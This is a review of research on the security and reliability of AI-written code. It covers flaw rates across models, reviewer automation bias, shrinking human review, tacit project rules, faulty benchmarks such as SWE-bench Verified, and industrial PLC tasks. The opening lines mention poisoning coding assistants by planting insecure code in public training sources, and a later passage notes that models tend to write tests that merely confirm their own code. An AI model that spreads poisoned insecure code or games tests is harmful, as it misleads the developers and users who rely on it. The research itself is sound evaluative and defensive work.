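People can also poison models by planting insecure code in the public sources they learn from. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when they used a poisoned assistant.

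### Flaw rates since 2021

To measure how often Copilot wrote insecure code, Pearce and colleagues gave it 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious continuation could introduce a dangerous flaw. Its suggestions produced 1,689 complete programs. Using a code scanner and their own inspection, the researchers judged about 40 per cent of these vulnerable, but they did not check whether the programs worked. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found the insecure share had fallen from 36.5 to 27.3 per cent.

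Santos de Moura and colleagues provide the best recent figures. They gave 32 models from seven companies the same 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, with 100 attempts at each, for a total of 380,800 programs. The instructions described what each function should do and did not mention security. One set of tests checked that the function worked, and another ran it on input that an attacker might use. The result they follow is a gap:

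gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's newest flagship in the study, 94 per cent of single attempts worked and about 66 per cent were also secure. This gap of 28 points was the widest among the newest flagships. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the narrowest, at 13 points. The programs in the gap work but are insecure, so all of them would wrongly pass if the only tests were functional ones.

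The trend is mostly good. OpenAI's gap was 30 points with GPT-4o in 2024. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. Google's gap barely narrowed, because its models got better at writing working code about as fast as they got better at writing secure code.

A newer model can still be worse at particular things. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 most troublesome types of flaw overall. On one task, older models searched for the user's text exactly as typed, but several of the newest flagships treated it as a regular expression, a search pattern that can keep a computer busy for a very long time if it is badly chosen. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that inefficient regular expressions were the most common problem among 853 scanner warnings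 on 675 AI-written code changes.

C had the highest flaw rate of the main languages for 27 of the 32 models. A C programmer has to write a function to make a visitor's text safe for display on a web page, while a Python or Go programmer can do this with one call.

Most models have hardly improved at avoiding two flaws. In one, the program copies an outsider's message into its log without removing the line breaks, so the outsider can forge a log entry. In the other, the program lets line breaks into the headers of a web reply. A single step fixes either flaw, and models are able to take it, since GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against the second. Companies train their models separately, yet nearly all the models omit this step, most likely because public code seldom includes it.

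These figures are limited because every task is a single function and some types of flaw have only one or two tasks. The benchmark is also older than most of the models, so some models may have been trained on it, which would make the newest ones look safer than they are.

### Larger programs, and what a scanner misses

Results are worse when agents work on whole projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 features from open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing what you want and accepting the code with little review. The best combination of agent and model produced a working feature in 57 per cent of attempts, but one that also passed the security tests in only 11.8 per cent. Human programmers had once written a vulnerable version of each feature, so the tasks are harder than average and the rate does not apply to code in general.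 The results are also limited to models from 2025.

In one task, an agent had to write a password-checking function for Django, a framework for building websites. Its function worked, but it returned immediately when there was no usable password to check, so an outsider could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a fake check in that case so that every reply takes about the same time. The request did not specify that replies should take equal time, but a security specialist would have expected it.

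When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, and the share that worked at all fell slightly.

Figures from real use rely mostly on scanners. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that vibe-coded changes introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, also found more high-risk vulnerabilities in AI code. But a scanner only finds the patterns it has rules for. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that, on one set of Copilot programs, a scanner found the expected flaw in 18 per cent of cases and manual inspection found it in 74 per cent. Scanner counts can therefore support a comparison between groups, but they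 probably underestimate the number of flaws.

### What people notice

The best-known experiment on this is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which 47 people, mostly students, attempted a series of programming tasks with security risks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 could not. On the student database task described above, 36 per cent of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, against 50 per cent of those without it. According to the paper's text, 36 per cent of the assisted group and 7 per cent of the others wrote code open to SQL injection, but the results table implies 21 per cent for the others.

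On a task about signing messages, the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. People with the assistant were nonetheless more confident that their code was secure than people without it, and those who trusted it most tended to give less secure answers. Security experience seemed to make people warier. On the database task, those with security experience copied 7 per cent of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 25 per cent for those without.

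Across all the tasks in this study, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the study does not prove that assistants lead programmers to write less secure code, although it is often cited as proof. Other early experiments also disagreed with it. Jost and colleagues describe one with 58 students in which the assistant added at most 10 per cent more security bugs, and another with 25 people in which it seemed to help on the harder problem.

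Jost and colleagues' own experiment is larger and newer. They hired 159 freelance developers to build a small website with user accounts and told all of them to pay attention to security. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Two researchers examined every program for five kinds of flaw.

| Working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
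|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Running code that a visitor typed in | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepting requests forged by another site | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The groups averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of five for security, and the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini seems to have helped with passwords and SQL injection but not much with the rest. The first column shows that people working alone also left in most of these flaws.

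Developers with more years of programming tended to write more secure code, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Security experience made no significant difference, and developers who reported some scored slightly lower than those who reported none. This does not fit well with Perry and colleagues' result, but Jost and colleagues counted a single course as security experience, so the developers who reported it may not have been experts.

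Both experiments measured finished code, which does not show what people noticed while producing it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 directly observed coding sessions. Only two people caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the generated code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns and learned of a kind of attack they had not considered. The other 12 did not check for security or were satisfied with flawed code. The sample is small, but this is the closest thing to a detection rate in this research.

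### Automation bias

Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer with too little scrutiny, can affect reviewers even when the machine is there to help them review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment where 29 professional developers reviewed code, some of them starting from an AI-written review. Those who had the AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), in an account of what appears to be the same experiment, adds that these developers found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

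Experienced developers take shortcuts too when they supervise agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they tend to assume that the agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, and that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small tests of individual functions). The second assumption is particularly risky here because most of these security flaws pass functional tests. In *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a survey with 269 usable responses, developers often accepted suggested edits because they looked plausible, without checking them for security.

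People do not always prefer AI-written code, though. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities and asked them to pick the better one. The researchers then told them that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI models had written both, and let them choose again. Some participants switched to the fix labelled as human, and a few admitted the bias, but most ignored the label. All the fixes had already passed their tests, so the experiment measured preference.

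*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) used a similar deception with code that contained planted bugs. The supposed seniority of the code's author biased the reviews, but a label saying whether the author had used AI did not. Labelling generated code therefore seems unlikely to make reviewers much more careful. A label may change which of two answers people prefer when comparing them, but programmers usually choose between accepting the code and spending time reading it.

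All of this evidence is thin for such an important question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written code.

### More code than anyone can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, AI tools wrote about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

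The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Human reviewers approved about half of pull requests without comment. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

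He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The company did not undo changes more often than before, and programmers did not follow AI-written changes with unusual numbers of bug fixes. This is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, but these measures reveal little about security, because programmers undo a change when something stops working, and a login page with an injection flaw works normally until somebody attacks it.

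The company also encouraged AI use more than most companies do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in public AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

Generated code can also be slower to review properly. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that reviewers have to reconstruct the intent behind the code, because no human formed one and there is nobody to ask. Reviewers therefore lose the kind of conversation that helped the laser builders. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) reports that some teams have responded with rules, including a limit of 500 lines per pull request and a requirement that authors review generated code themselves before sending it to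 a colleague.

### Models that find what reviewers missed

The same models can be very good at finding flaws. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* cites previously unknown vulnerabilities that models found in code already heavily fuzzed (tested automatically with huge numbers of odd inputs) or examined by expert human testers. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, including some of a kind that ordinary scanners could not look for. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

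Models can find many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that particular flaws in generated code were exploitable. The models identified 70 of 89 such flaws (79 per cent) when given the code back to review. Yet they wrote vulnerable code more than half the time, and telling them to write securely lowered the rate by only four percentage points. Much of the knowledge is therefore in the models, and asking them separately to look for flaws brings out far more of it than reminding them at the start to write securely.

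False alarms are the main drawback. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six general models from early 2026 and found that they wrongly flagged between 10 and 50 per cent of sound functions. Even a 10 per cent rate matters when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 functions in 1,000 are flawed, and a model catches 40 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the other 950. The reviewer then has 135 warnings to check, 95 of them false. That is still far fewer than 1,000 functions, but somebody has to be able to tell the real flaws from the false alarms.

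Dahiya and colleagues also had models attack five working web applications without seeing the code. General models found 4 to 8 per cent of the 118 known flaws, and 10 to 19 per cent with standard security tools. Specialised agents that followed a structured method for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) found more than half of the flaws in each family. These results suggest that some of what professional testers know can be written down as a procedure that a model can follow.

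It makes sense to let models do most of the searching for flaws, in a separate step from writing the code, and to have a person judge what they find. At least where a mistake would be serious, human reviewers should probably read the code before they see the model's comments, since the experiment with 29 professionals suggests they will otherwise check only the places the comments mention. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise manually checking code that writes logs or web headers, whichever model produced it. They also recommend giving the model safe functions from the start, which takes an expert some effort once and then protects every later request.

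Tests are less suited to full automation. *Vibe Coding* warns that a model whose goal is a passing test suite tends to write tests that confirm the code it has just produced. For the Django password check, such a suite would try a right password and a wrong one, and pass. Someone who knows how attackers find usernames has to add the requirement that all replies take about the same time. The timing test can then run automatically on every change.

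## Software projects with rules that nobody wrote down

Any security specialist could have said what was missing from the Django password check. Many programs also depend on rules that hold only inside one project, and often only its developers know them. New programmers learn these rules over months, largely when colleagues object to code that breaks them. An AI agent usually starts each task without having learned them.

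### Tasks built on unfamiliar code

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models handle code that is unlikely to have been in their training data. It uses software frameworks (large packages that other programs build on) created since March 2024, and 25 projects that use them. In each task, the model has to write one function of a project from a description. The 131 functions have an average of 8.6 tests each, and a function counts as solved only if it passes all its tests.

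Models working without tools solved at most 8.9 per cent of the tasks, although they score above 90 per cent on older benchmarks of short, general exercises. One small model's most common mistake was to call functions that the framework doesn't have. Agents could also read the framework's documentation and source code, but two open-source agents running on a weaker model still did slightly worse than that model alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 34.2 per cent, against 6.1 per cent for the model it runs on when used on its own. The 34.2 per cent figure is an average that gives four fields equal weight, though one seems to have only eight tasks. If every task counts equally, the result is nearer 28 per cent.

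Part of the problem was therefore simply rare knowledge, which a good agent can look up. But most of the functions still failed.

### Supplying the code was not enough

Much the same group tried to find out why in *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave the KoCo-Bench tasks to OpenHands, an open-source agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent solved 25 of the 131 tasks (19.1 per cent).

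They then gave the agent the source code of everything that the correct answer depended on, so it no longer had to search for that code. This raised the rate by 19.9 per cent in relative terms, to about 23 per cent, or 30 tasks. Next they had the agent explore the project and summarise the domain knowledge behind the code, and supplied those summaries as well. This raised the rate by only a further 4.8 per cent in relative terms, to about 24 per cent.

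So finding the right code was not the main obstacle. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked tacit knowledge, meaning business rules and conventions that developers absorb through practice and never document. The experiment alone can't establish this, since the remaining failures could also come from weak reasoning, a poor task description or a faulty test. But Jiang and colleagues also read the failed attempts, and the one they describe in detail is convincing.

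### A function that ran and failed every test

The agent had to write a function that sets up a document search engine. Such an engine cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the engine converts it too, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and sends them to a language model, which writes the answer.

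The agent's function ran without error and returned a working engine, but it passed none of the tests because it broke two unstated project conventions.

One of these rules concerned a template that the project applies to each question before converting it into numbers. For example, the template might turn "refund deadline" into "Find text relevant to: refund deadline". The passages have to go through the same template, or their numbers can't be properly compared with those of the questions. The agent converted the passages without the template. Nothing crashed, but the engine would have found worse passages.

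The other concerned a shared directory of language models, called the router. The agent passed a language model directly to the search engine, which was all the engine needed. But it did not register the model in the router, where other parts of the program, such as the one that breaks complex questions into simpler ones, look up their model. Those parts would silently use a default model and give wrong results.

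The function looked complete, like the TEA laser with the long lead. A developer on the project could have corrected the function's two mistakes in a few lines.

### What the agent did not notice

Jiang and colleagues draw three properties of such knowledge from this case and others. Two of them are that it is latent and dispersed. It is latent because people seldom notice it when they read the code, but discover it when they write some and get it wrong. It is dispersed because it spans several parts of the code. The router rule describes how the function that registers a model and the functions that look one up depend on each other, so somebody who studied each function separately could miss it.

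Most important for testing, an agent that lacks this knowledge does not notice the gap. The record of the agent's work shows no search for either convention and no sign of doubt before it submitted the function.

The laser builders found out that something was wrong when the laser didn't fire, but this agent got no such signal. Better search tools won't help an agent that doesn't think to search, and asking it whether it needs more information is a weak safeguard for the same reason. Either a test has to fail or somebody who knows the project has to point out the problem.

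### Practice inside the codebase

PRAXIS, the system the paper is named after, lets the agent make its mistakes before the real work starts. It picks existing functions that seem likely to embody the project's rules, including those that many other functions call. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs, and the system keeps the function only if those inputs cause more than 80 per cent of its lines to run.

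The system then deletes the body of the function and prompts the agent to write it again. It runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent every difference in the results. The agent has up to three rounds to remove the differences. If it fails, the system shows it the original code.

The agent writes notes based on the differences. Each note records a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the search engine, the rule might be to apply the template to passages because the project applies it to questions. The system attaches the note to the function it came from and copies it to related functions, up to four steps away, where it seems relevant. When the agent later opens or edits one of those functions, the note appears alongside the code, so the agent doesn't need to know to look for it.

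The confidence figures deserve some suspicion. The system hides notes rated below 0.7, and when several notes state the same rule it merges them:

merged confidence = 1 − (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × …

Two notes rated 0.5 would both stay hidden from the agent, but merging them produces a note rated 0.75, which the agent sees. The formula for combining the ratings makes sense when the sources are independent, but here the same model wrote both notes and may have made the same mistake twice.

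With PRAXIS, the agent solved 42 tasks (32.1 per cent). The best competing system solved 36 (27.5 per cent), which gives the reported relative gain of 16.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in the average share of tests passed, but they don't report one for the number of tasks solved, and a lead of six tasks is weak evidence.

The comparison with the same agent and model without PRAXIS is stronger, at 42 tasks against 25. But the gain varies a lot between models:

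| Agent and model | Tasks solved without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable model with little knowledge of these projects has the most to gain. That may be right, but GPT-5.5 oddly started below the older DeepSeek model, and some of its gain may come from fixing whatever caused that low start. On a separate set of bug fixes in six scientific programs, PRAXIS raised the success rate from 27.2 to 31.2 per cent.

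### Tacit, or only implicit?

The example given by Jiang and colleagues suggests that this knowledge was implicit in the project, although they say it exists only in developers' minds. The code that handles questions applies the template, and the code that splits questions looks in the router. Someone who compared those parts with the new function could have worked out both rules.

One of their experiments supports this interpretation. They removed the practice stage and had the agent write its notes straight from the source code. It still solved 36 tasks, so 11 of the 17 extra tasks did not depend on practice. The paper says the drop from 42 to 36 confirms that nobody can recover tacit knowledge by analysing source code directly, which is much too strong. Practice helped, but so did notes written from the code alone, as long as they reached the agent at the right moment. When the team kept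 the practice but replaced the automatic delivery of notes with an ordinary search, the agent solved 37 tasks.

A rule can be both tacit for a developer and implicit in the code that developer wrote. In practice, an AI agent can learn the rule only if it has left a trace the agent can access. PRAXIS compares the agent's code with existing code, so it can recover what the project does, but not why somebody chose a particular template or which customers would complain if it changed. Shaw noted the same gap in other AI tools.

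The method also treats the existing code as correct. If the original function has a bug, the agent's correct version will differ from it, and the system may record the bug as one of the project's rules. A new project has no code for the agent to practise on.

Two volunteer engineers checked a random sample of 75 notes. About a third described business rules, such as how the project scores a result, and most of the rest covered the project's usual way of calling functions, unstated assumptions about inputs, and what to do when something fails. The engineers rated the notes 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness but only 3.62 for how easily they could trace the evidence. Nothing suggests that these engineers had worked on the projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would be better judges because they know which habits are deliberate and which are accidental. They should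 also find it easier to correct a list of notes than to write down everything they know from scratch.

### When a correct solution fails

All these scores depend on the assumption that a failed test means a bad function. That seems fair in the search engine example, since both conventions affect how well the program works, but it is less obvious for the benchmark as a whole. *KOCO-BENCH* explains that the expected results came from running the original code. Where a function had no output to compare, the test checked the sequence of calls it made. A sound solution that worked differently from the original could therefore fail.

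This has been a serious problem in the best-known benchmark of its kind, SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with tests taken from the developers' fixes. The model sees the report but not the tests. OpenAI compiled the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

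The screening left many faulty problems in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the problems.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one request to the developers of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests started.

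In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics package sympy fixed three bugs in a single change. The benchmark's description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed after fixing the bug they had been told about.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, are seriously flawed. A model that does very well on the flawed problems may have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from Django's public release notes.

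In this case the model learned an unstated rule from public text, but only because the project was famous and the change was years old. Its training text would not include such notes for a company's private code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

In a later post, OpenAI traced similar faults to the way open-source projects work. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details of a change in a long discussion, then write tests for that particular change. They don't intend the tests for judging other people's solutions.

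### Changes that pass but would not be merged

Conversely, some changes pass the tests even though the project would turn them down. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

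To see how consistent the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore treats 68 per cent as the best achievable result and scales the models' figures to match, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scores 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the automatic scores were 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or out of line with the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the problem, so style doesn't explain the whole gap.

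METR also looked for correct changes that the tests had rejected, and found them for only one of 27 issues. This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two teams counted different things. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution to the problems that were hardest for its model, while METR checked specific changes that had failed, most of which were probably wrong.

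The study has clear limits. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after the maintainers comment, and METR says explicitly that it has not found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The changes were also small, since the human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks. METR's own staff reviewed the changes in that earlier study, so the newer study is better evidence of what maintainers want, but it is probably weaker evidence about large changes, where there are more conventions to break.

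The maintainers would have accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, although the same projects had already accepted them. They rated these changes as 90 per cent of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Part of it may come from the set-up, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. But some of a project's unwritten standards evidently depend on who is reviewing, and perhaps on the day, so an agent could not learn them as fixed rules.

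### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to put maintainers' judgment into a form that a computer can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain. Each task took more than 40 hours, or more than 6,000 hours of expert work in total.

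For every task, the maintainer wrote down what a change must do to be accepted. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Meeting the other criteria, such as readability, earns points. Ordinary tests check most of the behaviour, while a language model judges matters like style against the maintainer's written instructions. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, since a test that passes there has not detected the bug.

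The maintainers also had to check that their own criteria were neither too lenient nor too strict. They tried to get a passing score with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, and they wrote a valid solution that differed from the official one to check that it would pass. For tasks with many possible solutions, a language model can adjust the tests to fit the names the agent chose. The pylint solutions might have passed with that adjustment.

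Maintainers can spot problems that tests miss. In one task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could distinguish the two versions. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made consistent use of `LOG_WARNING` a blocking criterion.

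A zero seems harsh for a mistake that one review comment would fix, but the request was for all warnings to go through the new function, so the agent could have worked out the rule without inside knowledge. The score measures how often an agent gets everything important right without help. A team that reviews its agent's work and sends it back for correction will get more use out of the agent than you would expect from the score.

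Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, by which Cognition means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 per cent. A change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so the share of Opus's changes that pass must be at least 45.5 per cent and is probably higher. Its score therefore does not mean that maintainers would reject more than half of its changes.

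The new version also separates the models more. Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 10 points on the previous version and by 28 on this one. Models that look similar when the instructions are detailed may differ a lot in how well they fill in what the instructions omit, though the larger tasks could account for some of the difference.

While building the benchmark, Cognition also found mistakes in the maintainers' own work. It had people and AI agents check the reference solutions, many of which came from changes the projects had already merged. The checkers often found unusual cases that the merged code handled wrongly, and in 80 per cent of the tasks the final reference solution differs from what the project had accepted. One agent found a security vulnerability in a project's version, which a person confirmed and Cognition reported to the maintainers.

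## Control programs for factory machines

An agent working on a software project can read its code, but a program that runs a factory machine also depends on facts outside the code, such as how quickly a gripper closes or which way a conveyor runs. The people who built the machine know these facts but may never have recorded them in a file.

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and other actuators. It repeats one cycle, called a scan, for as long as the machine runs. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs the program once and sets its outputs. A scan might last 10 milliseconds on a fast machine, or up to a second in a chemical plant. The program keeps values from one scan to the next, so its behaviour can depend on something that happened minutes earlier.

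Engineers write these programs in languages defined by an international standard, IEC 61131-3. Structured Text most resembles ordinary code and looks a lot like Pascal. Others are graphical, such as function block diagrams, in which the engineer joins ready-made boxes with lines.

### Why there is little code to learn from

Manufacturers guard their control programs as trade secrets (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, 2025), so the datasets researchers have gathered from public sources are small. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025) lists three such datasets of about 600 to 1,500 examples each, and a private one of more than 14,000. *AutoPLC* (2024) notes that an earlier benchmark released only 23 tasks.

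Public code may also be in the wrong dialect. Each controller maker has its own version of the language, so a timer written for a Siemens controller will not compile on a Mitsubishi one. Mitsubishi publishes manuals, but they run to thousands of pages and some of the descriptions are images.

Kersting and colleagues, who work at the German research organisation Fraunhofer and at Mitsubishi Electric, measured how much the manuals help. They gave models 100 programming requests and compiled the answers with Mitsubishi's software. With a minimal prompt, 56 per cent of GPT-5's programs compiled. When the system also supplied relevant passages from the manuals and a list of the dialect's rules, 87 per cent did. This part of the problem is therefore fairly easy to solve, at least for someone who has the documents. But a program can compile and still do nothing useful, and they insist that a qualified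 engineer review all the code before it runs on a machine.

### The gripper that closes too slowly

A small example from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, shows how a program can get every command in the right order and still fail. A gripper has to take hold of a workpiece, and then a lift has to raise it. Here is a simplified version of the faulty logic, which assumes that the start signal stays on:

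```
Grip := Start;                      (* close the gripper *)
Wait(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);    (* run a 150 ms timer *)
Lift := Wait.Q;                     (* lift when time is up *)
```

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and a scan lasts 10 milliseconds. If the gripper closes in 0.12 seconds, this program works. If it takes 0.18 seconds, the lift starts three scans too early and leaves the workpiece behind. The corrected version uses a sensor:

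```
Grip := Start;
Lift := Grip AND Holding;           (* lift once the grip is confirmed *)
```

With a longer wait of 250 milliseconds, the timer version would also pass the simulation. It would work across the whole stated range, only a little more slowly. But on a real machine, low air pressure could make the gripper slower than specified. If there is no workpiece, the timer version raises an empty gripper, while the sensor version waits. A complete program would then raise an alarm.

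The correction depends on what the sensor detects, so somebody has to know which kind of sensor is on the machine. Some gripper sensors detect only that the fingers have reached the closed position, which also happens when there is nothing between them.

### A simulated factory with 100 tasks

Kim and colleagues, from Dongguk University in Seoul and the company MOAI technologies, built their benchmark to catch failures of this kind. They drew on 2,201 project files and engineering documents from real automation work, including PLC programs, wiring drawings and equipment manuals. Because the source files are confidential, the team extracted recurring patterns, such as "do not release the part until something supports it", and built 100 new tasks around them.

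Half of the tasks involve moving devices into position, and half involve handling materials. Easy tasks involve one basic function. Medium tasks involve several interdependent functions of one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment or space. The team runs each program under several conditions, such as with a fast gripper and a slow one, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs.

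The program and a simulated plant run in a loop. After every scan, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces according to the program's outputs, then computes the sensor readings for the next scan. The simulated gripper takes time to close, and its sensor turns on only once it is holding something.

The team revised 18 of the 100 task descriptions after four practitioners, each with at least five years in the field, reviewed them all. One description seemed to require the machine to return its parts in a fixed order, although another order was equally safe. Another left it unclear whether packages had to physically arrive before the job counted as done. These faults resemble the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but the practitioners caught them before anyone tested a model.

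To test the scoring, the team also wrote 72 programs that did the job in other valid ways, and all of them passed. It wrote another 542 programs with deliberate faults, and the scoring detected the intended fault in every one.

### Success, safety and the Execution Gap

Each run gets separate verdicts on success and safety, so a run can succeed and still have a safety violation. A run succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with the necessary steps in a valid order. It has a safety violation if the program breaks a stated rule, for example by moving a device into a space that another device occupies.

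Before the simulation, a simple check confirms that the program parses and uses the declared inputs and outputs properly. The Execution Gap is the share of accepted cases that then go wrong:

Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|

Here A is the set of cases whose program passed the check, F the cases where the task failed, and W the cases with a safety violation. A case with both problems counts once.

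Each model wrote three programs per task, or 1,419 programs per model. The check accepted 1,393 of GPT-5.5's programs. Of these, 289 failed the task without a violation, 215 failed it with a violation, and 16 completed it but had a violation. In total, 520 of the accepted programs (37.33 per cent) failed the task, had a violation, or both.

| Model | Easy cases succeeded | Hard cases succeeded | Cases accepted | Execution Gap |
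|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 24.5% | 98.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 13.7% | 82.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 19.2% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 91.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 1.2% | 65.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0% | 15.4% | 87.7% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 per cent of easy cases, 84.09 per cent of medium ones and 24.51 per cent of hard ones. The success rate fell only in the hard tasks, where separate jobs have to share a machine. But hard tasks are also much larger, and size alone could explain some of the drop. A hard positioning task has 128 input and output signals on average, while an easy one has about nine.

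The programs were both less successful and less safe on harder tasks. GPT-5.5's programs broke at least one safety rule in 65 per cent of runs on hard positioning tasks, compared with under 2 per cent on easy ones.

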